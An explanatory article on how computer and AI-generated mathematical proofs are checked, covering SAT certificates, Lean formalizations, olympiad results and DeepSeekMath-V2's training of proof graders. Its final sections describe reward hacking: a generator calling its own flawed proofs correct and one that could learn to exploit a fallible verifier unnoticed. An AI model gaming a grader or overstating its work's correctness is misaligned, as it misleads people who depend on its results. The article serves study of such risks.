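The first half of this theorem is easy to check, because a program can look up the colors of all 9,465 triples among the numbers up to 7,824 in about a second. The coloring is therefore a certificate, like Cole's factors. The second half requires ruling out all 2^7825 colorings of the numbers up to 7,825. Computer scientists know of no general way to give a short certificate for such an impossibility, and most doubt that there is one. Heule and colleagues had to produce a proof of almost 200 terabytes.

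They first turned the problem into a formula with one true-or-false variable for each number, where "true" means red and "false" means blue. Each triple adds two clauses, which are lists of alternatives with at least one that must hold. For 3, 4 and 5, the clause x₃ ∨ x₄ ∨ x₅ requires at least one red number, and ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄ ∨ ¬x₅ requires at least one blue one (∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not"). The formula for 7,825 has 18,944 clauses. A SAT solver is a program that searches for values of the variables that satisfy every clause, and any such values give a coloring. If a modern solver finds none, it can output a record of its reasoning for another program to check.

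### A proof made of clauses

The four clauses a ∨ b, a ∨ ¬b, ¬a ∨ b and ¬a ∨ ¬b make a formula small enough to refute by hand. If a is false, a ∨ b requires b to be true, while a ∨ ¬b requires it to be false. So a must be true, and the solver adds a to the list as a new clause. But then ¬a ∨ b requires b to be true and ¬a ∨ ¬b requires it to be false, so no values satisfy all four clauses.

The certificate for this has two lines: the clause a and the empty clause, which contains no alternatives and so can never hold. To check a line, a program assumes every alternative in the new clause is false and works out which values this forces on other variables. It accepts the line if two forced values conflict.

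Heule and colleagues used a certificate format called DRAT, which works this way on a much larger scale. A DRAT file lists clauses to add and old clauses to delete. An added clause need not follow from earlier ones, but it must pass a test which guarantees that a formula with a solution still has one after the addition. For example, Heule and colleagues added the requirement that 2,520 be red. The problem does not imply this, but swapping the two colors throughout a valid coloring gives another valid coloring, so if any exists, there is one in which 2,520 is red.

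If the clauses of the original formula count as axioms, a DRAT file is close to a formal proof. A program can check every line by a fixed rule, even though some lines do not follow from the lines before them.

### Splitting the problem into a million cases

One solver working on the whole formula would have been too slow, so Heule and colleagues used a method called cube-and-conquer. First, a solver that is good at dividing problems picks a number and branches on its two possible colors, then picks another number in each branch, and so on. It chooses numbers whose colors greatly restrict the rest. The list of choices along a branch is called a cube. The solver produced a million cubes, each fixing the colors of 12 to 49 numbers, and later split each cube again. A second kind of solver, better at finding short contradictions, then refuted the resulting cases.

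The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores, or roughly 35,000 hours of processor time. Heule and colleagues cut this from an early estimate of 300,000 hours by adjusting constants in the splitting rule by hand. Those constants don't need to be justified, because a poor choice would only have slowed the search.

Checking the result requires a refutation of every cube and a proof that the cubes together cover every coloring. The four color theorem has the same two parts, with reducible configurations in place of refuted cubes and unavoidability in place of coverage. Even after compression, the refutations took up 14 terabytes, which was too much to share, so Heule and colleagues published the cubes instead, in 68 gigabytes. Anyone can recreate the proof by rerunning the solver on the cubes, which takes about 13,000 processor hours. Checking the proof takes another 16,000.

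Heule and colleagues describe such a proof as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view, but they found a partial explanation of why the colorings stop at 7,824. In every valid coloring of the numbers up to 7,824, 5,180 and 5,865 have the same color, and 625 and 7,800 both have the other color. Both 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² equal 7,825², so 7,825 can be neither red nor blue. Anyone can check these sums with pencil and paper, but only the computer's case analysis shows that the four numbers must have those colors.

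### Checking the checker

The program that reads the certificate could also contain a mistake. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016), in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, designed a certificate format, GRIT, so simple that they could prove its checker correct. A DRAT checker has to work out which clauses lead to each contradiction, whereas GRIT lists those clauses in the order the checker should use them. A working GRIT checker fits in 25 lines of Python.

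They then defined the checking procedure in Coq and proved that whenever it accepts a certificate, the formula has no solution. The theorem holds for every certificate, including a corrupted one, so they could let an unverified program work out the order of the clauses. A mistake there could make the checker reject a good proof but not accept a bad one. Coq generated a runnable program from the definition. In 12 minutes, this verified program confirmed that the cubes cover every case. It also checked all one million refutations, 389 terabytes of data, in 2,608 days of processor time.

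This still established only that the formula has no solution. As Cruz-Filipe and colleagues acknowledged, that settles the original problem only if the formula encodes the problem correctly. If the encoding program had left out some triples, the result would still hold, because the missing triples would only add requirements. But if it had included three numbers that are not a Pythagorean triple, the formula could have no solution even though a valid coloring existed. Heule and colleagues' encoding program has only 19 lines of C, so a person can read it.

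Later work also addressed the encoding. The University of Southern Denmark's *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem* describes a Coq formalization of the original formula, the simplified formula, and the split into cubes. A journal article with the same title also states the coloring problem in Coq and relates the formula to it. Like Gonthier's readers, readers of this work must trust Coq and the computers. They must also trust Coq's translation of definitions into runnable programs and confirm that the separately run checkers worked on the same formula.

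### A long search with a short proof

SAT solvers are automated theorem provers for a very limited logic. McCune's earlier solution of the Robbins problem came from a prover that worked with equations. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins had asked whether Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not", follows from three laws about "or" and "not". Two of them allow a person to reorder and regroup a chain of "or"s. The third is

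¬(¬(x ∨ y) ∨ ¬(x ∨ ¬y)) = x.

Steve Winker had shown that it was enough to derive a certain weaker-looking condition from these laws. In 1996 McCune's program EQP derived it after searching for about eight days. EQP generated new equations by repeatedly substituting equals for equals, and most of them were useless. The proof it found was short enough for people to check by hand.

The Pythagorean triples proof is enormous because it consists of cases that each need their own refutation. Heule and colleagues do not know whether a human-readable proof exists. Mathematicians now combine solvers with other tools. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that a team at Carnegie Mellon University used SAT solvers, code written by language models and formal verification to settle another coloring-type question in April 2026.

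### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

Multiplying two 4×4 matrices in the usual way takes 64 multiplications of their entries. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Splitting each 4×4 matrix into four 2×2 blocks, then using his method both to combine the blocks and to multiply them, reduces the number to 49. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system introduced in 2025, uses language models to repeatedly rewrite programs and an automatic test to select the best ones. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how it reduced the number from 49 to 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement on this record since Strassen.

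A method of this kind is a list of products, together with instructions for adding them up to get the entries of AB. Each product multiplies a combination of entries of A by a combination of entries of B. Two of Strassen's seven products, for instance, are a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂. Expanding their sum gives

a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂,

which is the top right entry of AB, as it should be.

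The same expansion confirms AlphaEvolve's method. Each of the 16 entries of AB could contain any of 256 products of an entry of A with an entry of B, so there are 4,096 coefficients to check. Of these, 64 must equal 1 and the rest must equal 0. A short program can check them all in exact arithmetic. As with Cole's factors, nobody has to audit the search, which here involved language models and many discarded programs.

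The expansion never changes the order of two factors, so the entries can be matrices. Applying the method repeatedly multiplies N×N matrices in about N^2.792 steps, compared with about N^2.807 for Strassen's. The identity does not show that 48 is the smallest possible number of multiplications or that computers will multiply matrices faster. A later paper, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025), removes the complex numbers. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version with 48 multiplications and 204 simpler operations that works in any number system where one can divide by 2. It does not claim that this version is optimal or that it was measured to be faster.

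Checking takes more care if the machine's answer consists of rounded decimals. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) concerns the smallest exponent that any method can achieve for very large matrices. AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for numbers satisfying certain inequalities, and such numbers imply an upper limit on the exponent. A separate program rounds the numbers to fractions and checks the inequalities in exact arithmetic, replacing each logarithm with a nearby fraction chosen so that the rounding cannot make a false inequality look true. A reader who accepts this calculation still needs a proof that the inequalities imply the limit.

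### A counterexample that fits on a page

The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, concerns maps that send each point to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero constant everywhere, other polynomials can reverse the map. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample that he credited to the AI system Fable. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) writes it out:

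- f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A routine calculation shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere. The map sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, 1 + xy equals −1/2, so f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. No inverse can send one point back to three, so the conjecture is false for three variables. It is also false for more than three, since one can add variables that the map leaves unchanged. It remains open for two. *A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture* (2026), which builds on the map, points out that readers can check the refutation by hand without relying on Alpöge's announcement.

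### A counterexample that nobody can list

On 20 May 2026, two months before Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI said that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. This counterexample was much harder to check than Alpöge's. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a prominent advocate of Lean, describes what followed in the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026).

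The unit distance problem is to place n points in the plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Erdős showed in 1946 that a suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) such pairs for some constant c, which grows only slightly faster than n. He conjectured that the number could not exceed n^(1+ε) for any positive ε once n is large (Senger, 2026, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*). OpenAI's model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many n. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, soon showed that δ can be 0.014114. At that rate, doubling the number of points gives about one percent more than double the pairs.

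The counterexample is an infinite family of arrangements, so it takes a proof to show that they all have enough pairs. Counting the pairs in one arrangement could not refute the conjecture, which is about growth and is compatible with any single arrangement. Counting is also infeasible, since ScienceAlert's *Stunning AI Solution For 80-Year-Old Problem Shocks Mathematicians* reports that Sawin's arrangements overtake the grid only at around 10^2,000,000 points.

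That proof uses algebraic number theory. The points of a square grid correspond to complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. The model replaced these with numbers from larger systems called number fields. It kept the scale fixed and moved to richer and richer fields. In The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, Sawin explains that the obvious approach, taking larger and larger pieces of one number field, leads back to Erdős's bound.

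This works only if the fields do not become too complicated as they grow. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) measure this complexity by the root discriminant. The number of unit distances falls as the root discriminant rises, so the counterexample needs an infinite sequence of fields whose root discriminants stay below a fixed limit. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich developed a method in the 1960s that produces such a sequence, called an infinite class field tower. Anyone who checks the counterexample must therefore check this theory or trust the people who did.

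At first, the evidence was expert judgment. Nine mathematicians verified the argument and published a shorter version. Buzzard knew many of the mathematicians who vouched for the result and trusted a few of them, but he first asked whether there was a Lean proof, and at the time there was none.

### How the counterexample reached Lean

Within a week, the company Logical Intelligence had produced a partial formalization with its AI system. Buzzard and a colleague found that it proved the counterexample follows from the theorem in number theory. The theorem takes more than 100 pages to prove and depends on global class field theory, which no one had formalized in Lean. In 2025, Buzzard had thought that formalizing it was a fantasy.

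*Beyond the Library* (2026) describes another formalization of this kind, which AI agents wrote in 14,831 lines. It assumes two results from earlier papers, and its authors compared the formal statements of both with the originals by hand. A version of about 33,000 lines by a system called Aleph Prover assumes the same two results. In both cases Lean verifies that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but confidence in the assumptions still comes from the mathematical literature.

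On 26 June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a formalization that assumes nothing beyond Lean's axioms. He had directed the company's model Sol, which wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks. Mathlib has 2.3 million lines and took nine years to write. Buzzard ran the code in isolation from the rest of his computer, because a Lean file is a program and can contain harmful commands. He confirmed that it proved deep theorems in class field theory. The formalization is presumably longer than the partial versions mostly because it proves results that they assume, although Buzzard also found some of the code horrible.

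A different Lean proof, listed on Lean's package index, Reservoir, avoids the number theory but does not obtain a fixed δ. According to its documentation, the result is weaker than OpenAI's. The proof follows a one-page argument by Alpöge and uses only Lean's three main axioms. Both theorems refute a version of Erdős's conjecture, so a reader who read only their titles could easily confuse them.

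Buzzard checked another counterexample much more easily in July. A colleague sent him a 12-page AI-written paper answering a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's in algebraic geometry. Buzzard refused to read it and asked for a Lean version, which arrived four hours later and had 1,076 lines. He needed less than five minutes to confirm that the theorem used only Mathlib's definitions, that it stated the intended counterexample, and that Lean accepted the proof. He could do this without following the argument, but he had to know the subject well enough to recognize the statement.

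### A random test for matrix multiplication

All of these checks go through the whole certificate, but a checker can sometimes do much less if a small chance of error is acceptable. Suppose a machine outputs C as the product of two n×n matrices A and B. Recalculating AB in the usual way takes n³ multiplications. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds proposed choosing a column r of random zeros and ones, calculating A(Br) and comparing it with Cr. This takes about 3n² multiplications, because it multiplies matrices only by columns.

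If AB = C, the two results always agree. If not, the matrix D = AB − C has some entry d that is not zero. Suppose that d is in row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is then d·r_j plus terms that do not depend on r_j. Whatever those terms add up to, at most one of the values 0 and 1 for r_j can make the entry zero. The test therefore misses a wrong answer with probability at most 1/2. For example, let

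A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [2 0; 1 2] and C = [4 4; 10 9],

with semicolons separating the rows. The last entry of C should be 8. The test finds the mistake exactly when the second entry of r is 1, which happens half the time. After 20 independent tests, the chance of missing an error is at most 1/2^20, or less than one in a million. This holds for every possible wrong C, as long as whoever supplied C could not predict the random choices.

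Freivalds's test checks whether AB = C without deriving the equation from axioms, and an incorrect product can still pass. But the bound on its probability of error is a theorem with an ordinary proof. A person who uses the test relies on that theorem and on the choices being random.

### Interactive proofs

In the 1980s, computer scientists extended this idea to conversations between a prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier with little. The verifier asks random questions. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, but no strategy gives a prover more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

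In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed that a conversation between a prover and a verifier can establish that a formula has no solution. Their method represents true as 1 and false as 0, and replaces a clause such as a ∨ b with the polynomial 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it does not. Multiplying these polynomials gives a polynomial P that is 1 for every solution and 0 for every other choice of zeros and ones. The sum of P over all those choices is therefore the number of solutions, which the prover claims is zero.

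The verifier cannot add up 2^n values, so the prover sends a polynomial g in the first variable alone, which is supposed to be the sum of P over all the other variables. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) equals the claimed total. It then chooses a random number r, and the prover must justify the value g(r) in the same way, using the second variable. After n rounds the verifier has chosen a number for every variable and can calculate P at that point from the formula.

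A dishonest prover must send a wrong polynomial in some round. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so they almost always differ at a random r. If both sides calculate modulo a prime p larger than 2^n, the chance that a false claim survives all n rounds is at most nd/p. Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it takes an enormous amount of time.

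In theory, then, a prover could convince a verifier that 7,825 is impossible without sending 200 terabytes. This is impractical because in the standard protocol the prover adds up P over every choice of zeros and ones, whereas a SAT solver skips almost all of them. The conversation also convinces only someone who knows that the questions were random, because a prover who had seen them in advance could have prepared a false transcript.

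### Reading a few bits of a long proof

Checking random lines of a formal proof is not a reliable way to verify it. If one step in a million is wrong, a reader who checks ten random steps has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and others proved in 1992, shows that the proof can be rewritten so that a verifier needs to read only a fixed number of bits at random positions, no matter how long the proof is. A correct proof always passes. If the claim is false, any supposed proof fails at least half the time, and repeating the test makes the chance of accepting a false claim as small as needed.

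Early constructions of such proofs treat the symbols of the original proof as values of a low-degree polynomial and write out its values at many more points. Different low-degree polynomials disagree at most points, so changing one symbol of the original changes most of the new version. The rules for a valid step become equations. The verifier tests these equations at random points and checks whether the values come from a low-degree polynomial. A mistake in one line of the original therefore shows up almost everywhere.

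The theorem applies to every claim in NP, including the claim that a statement has a formal proof of at most n symbols. To write the new version, a prover has to start with a formal proof, because the equations express the fixed rules that such a proof follows, and a prose proof has no such rules. If the statement has no formal proof within the length limit, every string fails the test at least half the time, even if the statement has a persuasive prose proof.

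The verifier still has to read the statement and its definitions, and must also be sure that the prover cannot change the string after learning which bits the verifier wants. The method doesn't save the prover any work, because a computer has to go through the entire formal proof to rewrite it. OpenAI's prose argument of May 2026 could not have been rewritten this way. Alexeev's Lean proof could be, in principle, but rewriting its 1.2 million lines would probably take more computing time than checking them all with Lean's kernel.

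## Olympiad proofs in Lean and in prose

OpenAI's model wrote its disproof of the unit distance conjecture in prose, so mathematicians had to rely on expert readers until there was a Lean proof. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) allows a simpler comparison between checking by expert readers and checking in Lean. In this annual contest, school students have two sessions of four and a half hours each to solve six problems and prove their answers. Each problem is worth seven points, for a total of 42. In 2024 Google DeepMind tried the problems with a system that wrote formal proofs. A year later, DeepMind and OpenAI both did better with systems that wrote prose.

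### AlphaProof's training loop

The 2024 system, AlphaProof, builds a proof by choosing Lean tactics one at a time. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes its core as a neural network that receives the current state of a proof, which consists of the facts available so far and the goals that remain. The network outputs a list of tactics to try and an estimate of how many more tactics the proof will need.

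One example is the proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even. After `intro`, the state contains m = 2a + 1 and n = 2b + 1, and the goal is that m + n is even. The tactic `exists a + b + 1` leaves an equation that `omega` can prove. Lean also accepts `exists a + b`, but that leaves a false equation. A search program explores branches like these and spends most of its time on those the network rates as promising.

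DeepMind first trained the network on 300 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from Mathlib's proofs. Most of its ability came from the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts and training makes the successful choices more likely. This required far more problems than people had written in Lean, so DeepMind used a language model to translate prose problems into Lean, a process called autoformalization. The model turned about one million problems into about 80 million Lean statements by translating each problem multiple times.

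In each round of the loop, a scheduling program picks a statement and randomly assigns AlphaProof to prove or disprove it. AlphaProof searches until it finds a proof or disproof or reaches its computing limit. Lean checks the result, and the network trains on the tactics in the accepted proofs and disproofs. Failed attempts don't affect the network. The scheduler prioritizes new statements and those that AlphaProof solves only some of the time, and it allows more computing for a statement after failures.

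The reward is minus one point for every tactic, so shorter proofs score higher. If a tactic splits a goal into two parts that need five and nine more tactics, only the nine count. This favors splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

Lean checks these millions of attempts, so nobody has to grade them. The network can learn even from unfaithful translations. If a translation leaves out the word "positive", for instance, the resulting statement may be false, but the network can still learn from a valid disproof of it.

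During a search, AlphaProof fills the unfinished parts of a proof with a placeholder axiom. The standard Lean program therefore rechecks every completed proof, and a further test confirms that the proof depends only on Lean's three main axioms.

### The 2024 olympiad

DeepMind stopped training AlphaProof before the 2024 problems came out. Experts then translated five of the six problems into Lean by hand. An unfaithful translation does no harm in training, but here it would have led AlphaProof to solve the wrong problem. In earlier tests on 50 representative IMO problems, DeepMind's translation system got 60 percent right on its first attempt, but only a third of those in combinatorics, which deals with counting and arrangements. After a day, the experts still had no correct version of problem 5, which was also in combinatorics. In a side experiment, the translation system correctly translated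 problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof went on to solve.

Several problems asked contestants to find an answer as well as prove it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, proposed 500 candidate answers to each of these problems, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each candidate. It disproved 99 percent of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98 percent for problem 2, but only 7 percent for problem 6.

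To prove the remaining candidates, AlphaProof trained further on variants of the test problem. A language model wrote simpler, more general and otherwise altered versions of it in Lean, then altered the most promising ones again. In the published experiments, this produced hundreds of thousands of variants per problem. AlphaProof ran its usual loop on the variants and the original problem until it proved the original. On past olympiad problems outside geometry, this method raised the share solved from 43.7 percent to 58.3 percent and used, on average, the equivalent of 500 days on one Google AI chip per problem.

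At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof took two to three days to solve each of three problems, whereas contestants had nine hours for all six. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, because Mathlib lacked much of the geometry needed even to state such problems. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers graded the four solutions under the IMO's rules and gave each full marks. The total of 28 points was in the silver-medal range, one point short of gold.

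Lean had already checked AlphaProof's three proofs, including one for problem 6, which only five contestants solved. A person mainly still had to check whether the Lean statements matched the problems.

Two other formal systems, ByteDance's Seed-Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle, each solved five of the six 2025 problems, according to their developers. Both break a hard problem into smaller lemmas, use Lean's responses to revise their attempts, and have a separate program for geometry. Axiom (2026), a company with its own Lean prover, points out that the remaining 2025 problem was in combinatorics, like both problems left unsolved in 2024. The difficulty of stating such problems in Lean may partly explain these failures, but it cannot fully explain them, since the prose systems of 2025 did not solve the 2025 one either.

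### Prose proofs at the 2025 olympiad

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025) reports that both used general-purpose reasoning models, which solved five problems each. The models read the problems as the organizers wrote them and answered in ordinary mathematical prose. Simon Willison notes on his weblog that DeepMind's model worked within the contest's time limit.

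DeepMind's description of how it prepared the model, quoted in *google and openai get 2025 imo gold*, mentions reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data, a set of high-quality solutions to earlier problems, and general hints on how to approach IMO questions. The model could also pursue several possible solutions at once and combine them, and none of this involved a proof assistant.

The two companies' scores are equal, but different people awarded them. The IMO's own graders, called coordinators, marked DeepMind's proofs. *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025), written by a coordinator from both years, explains that each problem has a marking scheme, fixed before the exam, that sets out how many points typical kinds of progress will earn. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed DeepMind's 35 points and told reporters, according to The Independent, that graders found most of its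 solutions easy to follow. He also cautioned that the organizers could not verify how much computing power the AI models had used or whether people had helped them.

OpenAI had not officially entered the Olympiad. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* reports that the company recruited three former IMO medalists, who graded the proofs blind and had to agree unanimously before a proof counted. This procedure is demanding, but OpenAI chose the graders, and they worked outside the official process. According to Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026), the threshold for gold was 35 points, so losing one point would have reduced either result to silver. OpenAI published its proofs, though, so anyone who doubted the panel could read them.

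Wilkins (2025) reports in *AIs score top marks in mathematics* that some mathematicians were cautious because the companies disclosed little about their models, and that the change from formal language to prose raised concerns about verification. Secrecy about a model makes it hard to judge what it could do on other problems, but doesn't affect whether five published proofs are correct. The concern about prose is more serious, because checking prose proofs requires expert readers.

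### The 2026 olympiad

The IMO held its 2026 contest in Shanghai in July. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), announced afterwards that their models had scored 42 out of 42. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) notes that only seven of the 666 human contestants did so. Xiaohongshu said that companies received the problems after the students had finished, had to submit solutions within a set time, and sent them to the IMO's organizers for grading. It also said that the rules banned human intervention. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026), this included choosing among several of a model's solutions.

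The student scores come from the official scoreboard, but these two reports rely on the companies for the AI scores and quote no confirmation like Dolinar's the year before. Asharq Al-Awsat adds that the companies have not published enough to compare their models' size, computing use or number of attempts. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that Xiaohongshu plans to release its model, dots-note-3.0, openly, so outsiders may eventually be able to test it.

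An investor, Deedy Das, separately reported full marks for four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Jurnalul points out that Das ran this test himself and used AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude to grade it. The grader was thus related to one of the entrants. Whether those four scores deserve the same confidence as an official one depends on how well a language model can grade a proof.

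### Training a model to grade prose

Companies also need AI graders for training, because a proof kernel can't check proofs written in prose. Rewarding a model for matching a known numerical answer isn't enough, since faulty reasoning sometimes leads to a correct answer and many proof problems have no final answer to compare. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeekMath-V2, a system that addresses these problems. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained it to grade proofs, check the grades, and write proofs.

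Shao and colleagues first trained the grader, or verifier. They collected 17,503 proof problems from an online archive of contests and had an existing model write proofs for them. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or missing details, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and assigns a score s′. Its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the experts' score, so giving 1 to a proof the experts scored 0.5 yields a reward of 0.5.

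Under this reward, a verifier can give a flawed proof the right low score, list faults that aren't there, and still collect the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's reports and trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, on those grades. It scores each report on whether the faults exist and justify the verifier's score, and the verifier's reward is multiplied by the result. The average quality score that the meta-verifier gave the reports then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores for proofs remained as accurate as before. The increase shows that the verifier learned to write reports that the meta-verifier scores highly, but a fresh assessment by experts would be stronger evidence that the reports improved.

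The third part, the generator, writes proofs. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes. They changed the reward so that 76 percent of it depends on the verifier's score for the proof and 24 percent on the generator's assessment of its own work. The assessment earns the most if it agrees with the verifier's score and the meta-verifier approves of its reasoning. The formula gives these maximum rewards:

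| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator receives a reward of 0.24 for reporting a fatal flaw that the verifier has also found, and no reward for denying it. It does best by finding and fixing mistakes before it submits a proof.

A better generator makes subtler mistakes, so the verifier also has to improve. Shao and colleagues at first used more expert grading to improve it, then automated the grading. The verifier examines each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier votes on every fault it reports. If enough of the reports giving the lowest score are upheld, the proof gets that score. If no report contains a valid fault, the proof gets 1. The remaining proofs are sent to experts or discarded. This procedure completely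 replaced human grading in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

To solve the hardest problems, the finished model keeps 64 candidate proofs and writes 64 assessments of each. It uses the criticisms to rewrite the best candidates for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 assessments. It fully solved five of the six 2025 olympiad problems. On the 2024 Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. Experts graded these final proofs. Shao and colleagues also compared the model's first attempts with those of rival systems, but that comparison is weaker evidence because they used the model's own verifier to score the proofs.

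### How often AI graders are wrong

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compares the pass-or-fail decisions of three inexpensive language models with those of human graders on a benchmark of 1,000 proofs that people had already graded. For each proof, Grayzel also gave the models a correct proof of the same problem and the rubric for human graders.

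When all three models had to approve a proof for it to pass, human graders had also passed 85.5 percent of the proofs the models accepted. When two votes were enough, the models accepted 91.2 percent of the proofs that the human graders had passed, the highest share under any rule. Grayzel recommends requiring unanimity where accepting a bad proof would be harmful. More expensive models may not help much. On a sample of 200 proofs, two of the three cheap models agreed with the human graders about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, although a modest difference might not show up in a sample of that size.

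If the models' mistakes were independent, requiring three approvals should help more than this. For example, if each model passed one flawed proof in five, all three would pass only one in 125. The results suggest that the models tend to overlook the same flaws, though some of the disagreements may involve borderline proofs that another human grader would have passed.

The same problem affects DeepSeek's 64 assessments, which all come from one model. Repeated runs of Freivalds's test have a proven limit on the chance of error, but nobody has proven such a limit for language models. A model that can't recognize a flaw can miss it in all 64 assessments.

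Precision also depends on what share of the proofs are correct. Suppose a grader passes 90 percent of correct proofs and 10 percent of flawed ones. Given 500 of each, it passes 450 correct proofs and 50 flawed ones, a precision of 90 percent. On a hard problem where only 10 of 1,000 attempts are correct, it passes 9 correct proofs and 99 flawed ones, a precision of about 8 percent. A score on a benchmark with many correct proofs can therefore make a grader look much safer than it would be on an open problem. Grayzel's judges also had a correct proof to compare with, which doesn't exist for an open problem.

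### Training against a fallible grader

A grader's mistakes matter more when a generator trains against it, because training rewards whatever the grader accepts. Suppose the verifier gives 1 to a proof with a fatal flaw. As the first two rows of the table above show, a generator that also rates the proof 1 can earn the full reward, while one that correctly reports the flaw earns at most 0.76. When the verifier makes this mistake, training encourages both the flawed argument and false confidence in it.

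A search that generates many proofs and keeps the highest-scoring ones will favor correct proofs, but also flawed ones that the grader wrongly scores highly. DeepSeek's automatic labeling could then perpetuate the error, because a proof whose flaw every assessment misses gets a score of 1 and is used to train the next verifier.

Despite such errors, experts confirmed most of DeepSeekMath-V2's final contest proofs. Shao and colleagues also found that when the model had not fully solved a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its own work. Checking the verifier's reports and retraining it on difficult proofs probably helped. But this evidence comes from contest problems, where experts can readily tell whether a proof is right. On harder material, a generator could learn to exploit the verifier without anyone noticing for some time.

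AlphaProof faces much less of this risk. Its network also learns to produce whatever the checker accepts, but Lean's kernel can accept a flawed proof only through a soundness bug, like the one that allowed a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. There is still a risk that the formal statement doesn't match the original problem.

### Grading without a derivation

The prose systems of 2025 did not find their proofs by applying inference rules to axioms or write them as formal proofs. Only the claim about existence, of the three claims about derivation, applies to their work. The IMO's coordinators still graded DeepMind's proofs the way they grade students' proofs, without formalizing anything. So people can check a machine's reasoning even when it is not a derivation from axioms.

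The olympiad makes this kind of checking unusually easy. Its problems have known solutions and need only school mathematics, and graders have a marking scheme and only a few pages to read. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and its 722 manuscripts had none of these advantages. The coordinators also had only six problems to grade, whereas a company training a model needs grades for a huge number of proofs. DeepSeek had to use a fallible grader for that work, while AlphaProof could check its proofs with Lean's kernel.

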